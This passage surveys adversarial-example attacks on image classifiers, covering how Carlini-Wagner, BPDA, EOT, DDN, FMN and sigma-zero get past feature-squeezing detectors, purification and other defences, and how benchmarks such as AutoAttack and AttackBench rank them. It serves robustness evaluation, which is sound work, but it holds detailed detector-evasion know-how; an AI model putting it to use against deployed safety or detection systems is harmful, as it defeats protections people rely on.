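He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, adapted CW L2 to an early version of the detector, which compares the original image with a copy in fewer colours and a median-filtered copy. They sampled 100 test images from each dataset and kept those that the network classified correctly. The attack ran two copies of the network, one on the image and one on its median-filtered version, and used the gradients of both. Reducing the colours gives no usable gradient, so they left that step out of the gradient calculation but included it when checking each intermediate image. They kept only images that fooled the classifier with a detection score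 below 0.3076.

The attack succeeded on every image, with a mean L2 distance of 4.76 on MNIST and 0.601 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.38 and 0.214 without any defence. The adversarial CIFAR-10 images had an average detection score of 0.168, which is less suspicious than the unaltered originals' average of 0.225.

He and colleagues call the MNIST distortion "still very small", but this understates it, since Carlini and Wagner had judged that people begin to notice the changes at a distortion of 3.81. The detector made MNIST attacks more conspicuous but didn't prevent them. On CIFAR-10, a distortion of 0.601 is practically invisible.

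The CIFAR-10 figures also show that an adaptive attack can change images more than it needs to. When He and colleagues attacked colour reduction alone, the mean distance was 0.945. Against the combined detector it was 0.601. An image that gets past the combined detector almost always fools the network after colour reduction too, so the attack on colour reduction alone should also have been able to reach 0.601. It missed those closer images because it had no gradient for the colour reduction step and depended on finding a suitable image by luck.

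Sharma and Chen attacked the later version of the detector, with Xu's own networks and thresholds and 100 random images per dataset. They did not write the detector into the objective at all. They ran CW L2 on the undefended network, as Xu's group had, with nine search steps of 1,000 iterations, and raised the confidence parameter κ above the value of 10 used in the original test. These are the CIFAR-10 success rates, with the mean L2 distance in brackets:

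| κ | Untargeted | Next-class target | Least-likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% (0.27) | 0% (0.37) | 0% (0.45) |
| 30 | 78% (0.71) | 51% (0.90) | 6% (1.01) |
| 50 | 96% (1.42) | 98% (1.95) | 94% (2.13) |
| 70 | 100% (2.83) | 100% (4.71) | 100% (4.96) |

Xu's group had run CW L2 only with chosen targets. Accepting any wrong label raised the success rate from 0% to 32% without increasing κ. On MNIST, setting κ to 40 raised the next-class attack's success rate from 0% to 97%, at a distance of 4.94. BIM also evaded the CIFAR-10 detector on every image once ε was large enough, at an L∞ distance of 0.07 for untargeted attacks. On MNIST, BIM needed a distance of 0.9, which visibly ruins the digit.

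Adapting the attack to the defence seems to have helped on CIFAR-10, where He's group fooled every image at a distance of 0.601, while Sharma and Chen, who did not adapt their attack, needed 1.42 to fool 96%. The comparison is rough because the two detectors had different filters and thresholds. On MNIST the unadapted attack did better, fooling 87% of images at a distance of 3.59, against 4.76 for He's group. The missing gradient for colour reduction is a likely reason, since the MNIST detector reduces each pixel to pure black or white.

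### Obfuscated gradients

CW L2 and BIM both use the gradient to choose which way to move each pixel. The logit margin avoids the problem of a saturated softmax, as it did with defensive distillation, but it can't help if the gradient vanishes between the pixels and the logits.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can cause this.

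Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step with no useful slope. For example, the 16-level colour filter turns both 0.40 and 0.42 into 0.40, so its slope between them is 0. By the chain rule, the gradient for a pixel is the gradient at the filter's output multiplied by the filter's slope. If the gradient at the output is −2, the attack computes −2 × 0 = 0 and does not change the pixel. Yet raising the pixel above 0.433 would make the filter's output jump to 0.467, which would change the network's output.

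Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly alter the image or the network each time the classifier runs. The attack computes each step using one random version, and that step may not help against the next.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that process the image in a long loop, because the chain rule multiplies the slopes of all the steps. Fifty steps with a slope of 0.5 shrink the gradient by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and fifty with a slope of 2 enlarge it by the same factor.

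Each has a remedy. For a shattered gradient, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence to compute the logits, but replaces the broken step with a smooth stand-in when it computes the gradient. For a filter that barely changes the image, the stand-in can be a function that returns its input unchanged, with a slope of 1. The pixel in the example then gets a gradient of −2 instead of 0. Because the gradient is approximate, the attack usually needs more iterations.

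Against randomised defences, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Against defences that contain long loops, it can use BPDA or search over different variables, chosen so that the gradient does not pass through the loop.

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences accepted at the ICLR conference in 2018, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks circumvented six of them completely and one partially, within the distortion limits that the defenders had set. Some of the results were:

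| Defence | Accuracy under the defenders' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels encoded as strings of ones and zeros (CIFAR-10) | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving the image towards more probable pixel values (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" reports that one defence, Defense-GAN, was only partially circumvented. Defense-GAN replaces each MNIST digit with the closest one that an image generator can produce, and the attack on it succeeded on 45% of images.

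Adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same distortion limit, so adding the pixel encoding had made the network less robust. This is probably because the defenders trained the network with the encoding on images from an attack that the encoding had already disabled.

Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness claimed for the other two defences, both forms of adversarial training. In the original evaluation of one of them, a strong optimisation-based attack, run properly, had left only 16% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.015. A standard attack can measure a defence's robustness accurately if the gradients are sound.

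Several signs suggest that a classifier's gradients are not a reliable guide for an attack. The single-step FGSM may beat the iterative BIM, an attack without gradients may beat one that uses them, or random sampling may find adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed. The easiest sign to check with CW L2 is a success rate below 100%. The attack has no distortion limit, and with unlimited changes an attacker could replace the image with one from another class, so any failure means the search missed an adversarial example that exists.

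*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found this sign in classifiers that read marks on voting ballots. An iterative attack using cross-entropy left one network 16% accurate even with the limit on changes to each pixel at its maximum, where accuracy should have been zero. On another version of the network, FGSM reduced accuracy to zero but the iterative attacks did not.

### Advice to evaluators

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives as its main guideline that a defender should look for the attack most likely to defeat the new defence and show that this attack fails. Running even strong existing attacks with their default settings isn't enough, because researchers tuned them on earlier defences.

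The guidelines reject the zero-knowledge test outright as evidence of robustness. Carlini and Wagner included the test in their study of detectors to show that some defences failed even this. Other researchers then cited the study to justify using the test alone, and Carlini and Wagner regret not making its purpose clear.

Other recommendations follow from the same principle:

- State what the attacker knows and can change, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defence may keep a secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system.
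- Give the attack the whole defence, from input to output, and change the loss to suit it.
- Try at least one attack that needs no gradients and one that needs only the label.
- Publish the code and the trained network. When Athalye and colleagues tested the 2018 defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them.

The guidelines apply to attackers too. If a defence claims to resist L2 changes up to 1.5, an adversarial example at an L2 distance of 2 doesn't refute the claim. The guidelines also warn against treating their list as a test to pass, since a useless defence could satisfy every item.

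*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues studied thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and circumvented every one. The defenders had often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the papers proposing the defences, and close to plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss.

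### Recent cases

*Keep It Real* (2025) found the same failure in a defence that compresses and decompresses an image before classifying it. With a compression model called Hyperprior, accuracy was 78.84% under PGD using the defence's true gradients. A black-box version of PGD was more effective, which is one of the warning signs, and reduced accuracy to 48.76%. BPDA with a trained stand-in for the compression reduced it to 0.98%. Accuracy fell little under the adaptive attacks when the compression model produced more realistic images, so adaptive testing can also support a defence.

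A more elaborate defence, "ensemble everything everywhere", adds noise to copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, started with AutoAttack, as the defence's inventors had, and then adapted PGD step by step. They used 100 CIFAR-10 images and an L∞ limit of 8 brightness levels:

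| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Images made with a simple average in place of the defence's rule for combining layers | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and the CW logit margin as the loss | 11.3% |

None of these techniques was new. The CW margin helped in the last step, but Zhang and colleagues changed several things at once, so its share of the gain is unknown. The original evaluation code passed a test with planted adversarial examples only 60% of the time, so running that test would have exposed the problem earlier.

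*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) identifies two reasons why diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then removes the noise with an image generator, had looked robust. Earlier attack code computed the gradients incorrectly, and most evaluators tested each adversarial image only once, although the result varies randomly between tests. If an image fools the classifier on 20% of tries, a single test will usually record the attack as a failure, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

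With correct gradients and repeated tests, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. A further attack that changes broad areas of the image reduced it to about zero, even when the defence took a majority vote over several purified copies. *TARO* (2026) confirms this result for two purifiers on CIFAR-10, both at 0.0%, and reports that its own defence performs substantially better. However, the attack that changes broad areas doesn't stay within the usual limits on L2 or L∞ distance, so only the 17.19% figure is evidence against claims made under those limits.

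Kassis and colleagues also found that earlier attacks designed for diffusion purification did worse than standard attacks that used correct gradients, so designing an attack for a particular defence doesn't guarantee that it is strong.

### The case for a fixed attack

One reason defenders still report standard attacks is that two laboratories running the same attack with the same settings should get nearly the same number, so they can compare defences. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses AutoAttack for this reason, quoting its inventors' description of it as "parameter-free" and "user-independent". *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls testing with AutoAttack an unwritten rule. CW L2 can also be used to compare defences if everyone uses the same settings, but they often don't.

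The result of an adaptive attack depends on who designs it, and a high robust accuracy may only mean that the tester failed to find an attack that works. Defenders also have little incentive to break their own work. Adaptive attacks can also contain mistakes. The first version of Zhang's study reported results from images that exceeded the distortion limit by up to ten times, because each stage of the attack measured its changes from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the error. The corrected attack still broke the defence, and Zhang's group now saves its adversarial images and checks them with a separate program.

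This dependence on skill may not be permanent. Tramèr and colleagues insisted that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", but that now looks too strong. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 75 defences to break, each with its paper and code. Of these, 51 were researchers' own implementations and 24 were simplified versions written as exercises. The best agent broke 21% of the research implementations. In a later version of the paper, a combination of agents broke 37% of the research implementations and 87% of the exercises. The strongest model named in that version is Claude Opus 4, from 2025, so agents built on 2026 models can probably do better. An automated attacker could give evaluators a repeatable, adaptive procedure, although its strength would change with every new model.

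Defenders also point out that not every system faces an attacker who knows how it works. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) presents SAFER, a defence for classifiers that keep adapting to the images they receive. The paper claims protection only against adversarial images made using another network, and describes defending against an informed attacker as an open problem. This limited claim is legitimate, and attacks on a substitute network are the right way to test it.

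Any assumed limit on the attacker's knowledge has to match the actual threat. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues that a defender can't expect the defence method to stay secret, even if the model's weights do. An attacker who doesn't know about the defence can sometimes still beat it. Sharma and Chen used no information about feature squeezing to make their images, and raising κ was enough to get them past it.

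## Later attacks and benchmarks, and where the Carlini-Wagner attacks now rank

Newer attacks have replaced most parts of the Carlini-Wagner attacks, but the logit margin remains in use. Methods that need far fewer steps have replaced the search for c and the pixel-by-pixel elimination in CW L0.

### The margin, rescaled

According to Cinà and colleagues, most gradient-based attacks now use one of three losses: cross-entropy, the logit margin (which they credit to Carlini and Wagner) or a rescaled margin called the difference of logits ratio (DLR). BIM and PGD can use the plain margin by following its gradient instead of that of cross-entropy, with the step size and the limit ε unchanged.

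Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced the DLR loss in 2020 as part of AutoAttack. In its untargeted form it is

DLR = −(Z_true − Z_other) / (Z_first − Z_third)

Z_true is the logit of the true class and Z_other is the highest logit among the wrong classes. Z_first and Z_third are the highest and third-highest logits overall. The attack raises this number, and the network misclassifies the image once it is positive.

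In the discussion of target classes, the handwritten 9's three highest logits were 12, 8 and 6. The true class leads by 4, so the DLR loss is −4/(12 − 6), or −0.67. If every logit were 100 times larger, the lead would be 400 but the DLR loss would still be −0.67. The rescaling keeps inflated logits from affecting the DLR loss, whereas they make the gradient of cross-entropy round to zero and change the size of the plain margin.

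While the network classifies the image correctly, the numerator is the highest logit minus the second-highest. If the denominator were the same difference, the loss would always be −1 and its gradient would be zero. The denominator therefore subtracts the third-highest logit instead, so DLR needs at least three classes. The targeted version needs at least four, because it replaces Z_third with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits.

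For an L∞ attack, rescaling the logits is mostly a precaution. Such attacks usually use only the sign of the gradient, and multiplying the logits by a positive constant doesn't change the sign of the margin's gradient.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack runs four attacks within a fixed limit ε:

- APGD with cross-entropy. APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It begins with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and then continues from the best image so far.
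- APGD with the DLR loss.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that treats the network as linear around the current image, as DeepFool does, but keeps pulling the image back towards the original.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help.

Each attack runs only on the images that withstood the earlier attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. In the standard version of the code, the DLR and FAB attacks target nine wrong classes in turn.

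The amount of computation AutoAttack needs therefore depends on the defence. Scionis and colleagues counted forward and backward passes per image on CIFAR-10 under L∞. AutoAttack averaged 192 passes on a defence with no robust accuracy and 6,691 on one with 67.8% robust accuracy.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard launched later in 2020, ranks defences by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. For CIFAR-10, it limits perturbations to 8 brightness levels under L∞ and 0.5 under L2. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences that Scionis and colleagues tested, none had a robust accuracy above 67.8% at the L∞ limit. The Carlini-Wagner attacks contribute to these rankings only through the rescaled margin that AutoAttack uses.

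### Adjusting the distance instead of c

The search for c took the most computation in CW L2, but it is hard to skip because the best c varies widely between images. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* reports that, with nine search steps on MNIST, the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ depending on the image, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained networks often needed larger values than networks without that training.

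The attack in that paper, DDN, has no c. It keeps a current distance ε, which starts at 1, and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of cross-entropy at the current image and scale it to a fixed length.
2. Add it to the current change δ.
3. If the current image already fools the network, multiply ε by 1 − γ. If it doesn't, multiply ε by 1 + γ.
4. Stretch or shrink δ until its L2 length is exactly ε, add it to the original image, and clip the pixels to the valid range.

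At the end, DDN returns the closest adversarial example it came across. On the linear classifier used earlier to explain c, where the boundary lies at a distance of 0.5, a run with γ = 0.05 goes like this:

| Iteration | Distance ε | Fools the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.050 | yes |
| 2 | 0.998 | yes |
| 15 | 0.512 | yes |
| 16 | 0.486 | no |
| 17 | 0.511 | yes |
| 18 | 0.485 | no |
| 33 | 0.501 | yes |

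Once ε reaches the boundary, it jumps back and forth across it. One increase and one decrease together multiply ε by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the successful distances shrink by 0.25% with each pair of steps. After 33 gradients the result is within 0.2% of the true minimum. On a real network the direction also has to improve, which takes longer.

DDN returns to cross-entropy, which performed worse than the logit margin in Carlini and Wagner's comparison. Cross-entropy can grow without limit and outweigh a distance penalty, but DDN has no such penalty. The cross-entropy gradient also changes enormously in size during an attack, but DDN scales every gradient to the same length. Scaling has no effect on a gradient that has rounded to exactly zero, so DDN would probably have trouble with a distilled network that is easy to attack using the logit margin.

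DDN reached distances comparable to those of CW L2 with about 100 times fewer iterations, sometimes as few as 100. An untargeted attack on 1,000 ImageNet images took less than 10 minutes, compared with more than 35 hours for CW L2. DDN also made minimum-norm attacks fast enough for adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 network trained on DDN examples kept 67.6% accuracy at an L2 limit of 0.5, versus 56.1% for one trained with PGD.

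The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), published in 2021, extends the idea to L0, L1 and L∞ and brings back the logit margin as the loss. Its steps differ from DDN's mainly in how they set ε:

1. Compute the margin and its gradient at the current image.
2. If the attack hasn't succeeded yet, estimate how far away the boundary is by dividing the margin by the length of the gradient, and set ε to the distance already covered plus this estimate.
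3. After the first success, shrink ε whenever the image fools the network and enlarge it whenever it doesn't. After a success, ε can't exceed the best distance so far.
4. Take a step of a set length along the gradient, and bring the change back within ε if it is too large.

On the linear classifier, where the margin was 1.5 and the gradient's length was 3, the estimate in step 2 gives 0.5 immediately, while DDN took 15 iterations to get close. FMN also shrinks its adjustments to ε during the run, whereas DDN's γ is constant. For L∞, FMN measures the gradient by the sum of its absolute values, because moving every pixel by s lowers a linear margin by s times that sum.

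The default settings of CW L2 allow up to 90,000 gradient steps per image and target. DDN and FMN typically take between 100 and 1,000, all in one run. Two other recent attacks, PDPGD and ALMA, keep a weight similar to c but update it at every step instead of starting a new run for each value.

### A pixel count with a slope

CW L0 had to eliminate pixels one by one because the exact count gives gradient descent nothing to follow. *σ-Zero* replaces the count with a smooth approximation:

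Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

With σ = 0.001, a single changed value contributes the following:

| Size of the change | Exact count | Smooth count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.994 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.091 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Large changes count almost fully whatever their size, so shrinking them slightly barely lowers the count, but shrinking a change from 0.1 to 0.01 removes most of its contribution. At each step, σ-zero follows the gradient of the logit margin plus this count (divided by the number of input values), then sets every change smaller than a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold when the image fools the network and lowers it otherwise.

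σ-zero can change a value again one step after resetting it, whereas CW L0 freezes a pixel permanently. σ-zero also finishes in one run of about 1,000 steps. CW L0 needs roughly 18,000, judging by the running times Xu's group measured on CIFAR-10.

### The AttackBench ranking

AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. Each attack gets 2,000 passes per image and may produce any wrong label. For fixed-budget attacks such as APGD, the benchmark adds a search for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds. It also records the closest adversarial example found during each run, even if the attack returns a worse one at the end.

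The benchmark takes the smallest distance that any attack found for each image and treats these as the results of an ideal attack. It then scores every real attack by how near it comes:

optimality = (B − A) / (B − A*)

A is the area under the attack's curve of robust accuracy against ε, and A* is the area for the ideal attack. Both areas stop at ε₀, the distance at which the ideal attack has fooled the network on every image. B is the area for an attack that finds no adversarial examples, which equals the network's ordinary accuracy multiplied by ε₀.

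Suppose the smallest known distances for four correctly classified images are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and an attack finds 0.01, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.06. Here ε₀ and B are both 0.04. Each area equals the mean distance, with distances above ε₀ counted as ε₀. A* is therefore 0.025 and A is 0.0275, so the attack's optimality is 0.0125/0.015, or 83%.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a short summary of the benchmark, name σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the attacks that consistently did best. The next table compares the best CIFAR-10 scores with those of the Carlini-Wagner attacks, averaged over the five networks:

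| Distance | Highest score | Best CW implementation |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | not tested |
| L2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | 81.8% |
| L∞ | APGDₜ, 97.6% | 63.0% |

If only the best implementation of each L2 attack is counted, CW L2 ranks about ninth out of 15. CW L∞ does much worse, scoring 63.0%, about the same as the 62.9% for FGSM with a search over ε. One network partly explains this low score. The CW L∞ version in the library AdvLib fooled that network on every image but scored only 0.6%, which means that nearly all its adversarial examples were farther than ε₀ from the original images. Its average over the other four networks is 78.6%.

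The L2 results vary with both the network and the library:

| CW L2 version | Undefended | Adversarial training | Training for unseen attacks | Gradient obfuscation | Certified defence | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0 | 94.4 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 58.2 | 81.8 |
| Foolbox | 95.8 | 94.4 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 58.3 | 78.6 |
| CleverHans | 95.5 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 44.0 | 78.3 |
| ART | 84.8 | 68.8 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 46.6 | 69.4 |
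| TorchAttacks | 65.3 | 84.4 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 60.3 | 64.8 |
| DDN (Foolbox), for comparison | 98.0 | 96.6 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 88.7 | 92.9 |

On the undefended network and the one with ordinary adversarial training, the best CW L2 versions are only one or two points behind DDN. Most of the difference in the averages comes from the certified defence, where CW L2 trails by nearly 30 points.

The limit on passes puts CW L2 at a disadvantage. It allows about 1,000 gradient steps, so an attack that tries nine values of c would have only about 110 steps for each. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, Adam needed up to 1,000 steps per value to get close to the optimum in most cases. DDN can use all its steps in one run. The ranking therefore shows how well each attack performs with few steps, which is what most evaluators need to know, but not whether DDN would still beat CW L2 if CW L2 had its default 90,000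 steps.

The success rates support this reading. CW L2 has no limit on distance, so it should eventually fool any network on every image. On the network with gradient obfuscation, the AdvLib version succeeded on 94.8% of images, the TorchAttacks version on 51.4% and the ART version on 36.9%. The weaker versions evidently stopped before they found a workable value of c or a useful direction.

Scores for attacks that often fail also look unreliable. TorchAttacks' APGD made one forward pass on the undefended network and computed no gradients. Its recorded success rate was 5.2%, about the share of images that such a network misclassifies without an attack. The formula should give it a score of zero, but the published table lists 66.2%. The low scores for the ART and TorchAttacks versions of CW L2 may therefore still be too high.

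### The same attack in different libraries

One of the largest gaps between two implementations of the same attack is for APGD under L1, where the original code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and the ART version scored 26%. (The 2025 summary attributes the 90.9% to AdvLib instead.) Cinà and colleagues inspected the code and found that ART starts the attack from five random points by default, while the other implementations start from one. The extra starts use up the passes before the search reaches small values of ε. ART's version isn't necessarily wrong and might do well with a larger budget.

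ART's CW L2 has a similar problem. It computes two gradients where one would be enough, so it can take fewer than 500 steps within the limit.

On ImageNet, AdvLib's APGD scored 95.9% under L2 and 97% under L∞, while the original code scored 36.2% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues point out that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, while the original used cross-entropy. The ImageNet gap isn't strong evidence for losses based on logits, such as DLR, because on CIFAR-10 the original code did slightly better under L∞, averaging 97.5% to AdvLib's 96.2%. Something other than the loss probably caused most of the gap.

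They also found programming errors. For example, one version of DeepFool crashes on certain labels, and one version of FMN crashes under L0. An evaluation that reports only "CW" or "APGD" leaves out the library, which can matter more than the choice of attack. On the undefended network, the scores for CW L2 differ by 31 points between AdvLib and TorchAttacks, while DDN scores two points higher than AdvLib's CW L2.

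### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

No attack in AttackBench reached 100%, so combining several should give a tighter measurement. In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues published a method for combining attacks within a fixed number of passes. It draws on seven minimum-norm attacks: DDN, FMN, σ-zero, ALMA, PDPGD, its simpler relative PDGD, and a new minimum-norm version of APGD. They measured how much each attack improved on 17 defences with every additional block of passes. They then built an ensemble by repeatedly adding the block that gained the most optimality per pass.

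The pool doesn't include the Carlini-Wagner attacks, but the ensembles can include runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes, and they accept any misclassification that results. On CIFAR-10 this amounts to Carlini and Wagner's best-case procedure from 2016. With a total of 12,000 passes, targeted runs take up 4,700 in the L2 ensemble, 5,200 in the L0 ensemble and only 100 in the L∞ ensemble.

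The selection left out DDN, although it had tied for first place under L2 in AttackBench. A strong attack adds little if the others already find equally close examples. Scionis and colleagues never tried CW L2, so its absence does not show whether it would have been selected. Its default settings would have exceeded the budget, since a single target could take 15 times the budget of the whole ensemble.

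They compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on 13 other defences. The table gives the number of defences on which the 12,000-pass ensemble did at least as well:

| | Optimality over the whole curve | Robust accuracy at the usual ε |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Under L2, the ensemble gave a robust accuracy 1.5 percentage points lower than AutoAttack's on average, and on one ImageNet defence it gave 15.5% rather than 20.3%. Under L∞, the two methods were almost equal. AutoAttack's average optimality was 99.2% and the ensemble's was 99.6%, but AutoAttack gave slightly lower robust accuracy at the usual ε. Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between ten values of ε, which could account for some of the difference in optimality.

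Because the ensembles give upper bounds, more passes can only lower a defence's curve. If a new defence does worse after 4,000 passes than an established one does after 12,000, the evaluator can reject it without running the remaining passes. However, all seven attacks depend on gradients. For a defence that may be obfuscating its gradients, AutoAttack is safer because it includes the gradient-free Square Attack, and an adaptive attack is better still.

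### Carlini-Wagner attacks in recent evaluations

Researchers still use CW L2, often to produce test images rather than to measure distances. The 2026 study of response profiles in vision-language models used it, with c fixed at 5, to produce images for testing a detector.

*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) used a Carlini-Wagner attack to measure distances. Vision transformers combine parts of an image using attention weights. Differential attention computes two sets of these weights and subtracts a multiple of one from the other, to cancel noise that both contain. Takahashi and colleagues argue that the subtraction can also amplify small changes to the image.

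They trained networks with 1 to 12 attention layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and attacked them with PGD and AutoAttack under L∞ and with CW under L2. Single-layer networks with differential attention were easier to fool than those with ordinary attention. With an L∞ limit of one brightness level, the attacks succeeded less often as the number of layers grew. With a limit of four levels, they succeeded on most images at every depth, so the success rates were of little use for comparing depths. Under CW L2, deeper networks still required larger changes before the attack succeeded on every image.

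CW L2 adds a second norm here, and its distances remain informative when success rates are close to 100%. But the evidence is weaker than it could be. The paper links to the implementation but doesn't give the number of steps, κ or c. Deeper networks may also be harder to search, which would increase the distances too. The distance needed to fool the network on every image depends entirely on the hardest image, so a median would have been more reliable. AutoAttack shows the same trend at one brightness level, which makes a real effect plausible, but the CW L2 results alone wouldn't establish it.

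Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, describe the Carlini-Wagner attacks as a stronger test than FGSM but leave them to future work. They ran only untargeted PGD under L∞, on two open models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. The attack took between 5 and 30 steps, depending on ε. These are the shares of 500 questions that each model answered correctly:

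| Limit in brightness levels | 0 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 128 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.4% | 80.4% | 79.0% | 76.8% | 67.4% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 42.8% | 36.2% | 33.0% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 31.4% |

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.2 Vision was more robust in relative terms because its accuracy fell less. But its accuracy was higher with a limit of 128 levels than with 8, even though the larger limit allows every image that the smaller one does. Sampling error, which they put at 3 to 4 points, could explain some of this. With a limit of 255 levels, the attacker can replace the entire picture. A model can still guess some answers without seeing the picture, but accuracy that barely changes as the limit grows more likely means that the attack was too weak.

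A minimum-norm attack would have made this easier to detect, because any failure on a question would have indicated a problem with the search. CW L2 could serve this purpose if someone adapted its margin to written answers, for example by comparing the scores of the possible next words at the point where the answer should change. However, its search over c would take a lot of computation on a model with 13 billion parameters, and DDN or FMN should give the same kind of measurement with a small fraction of that computation.
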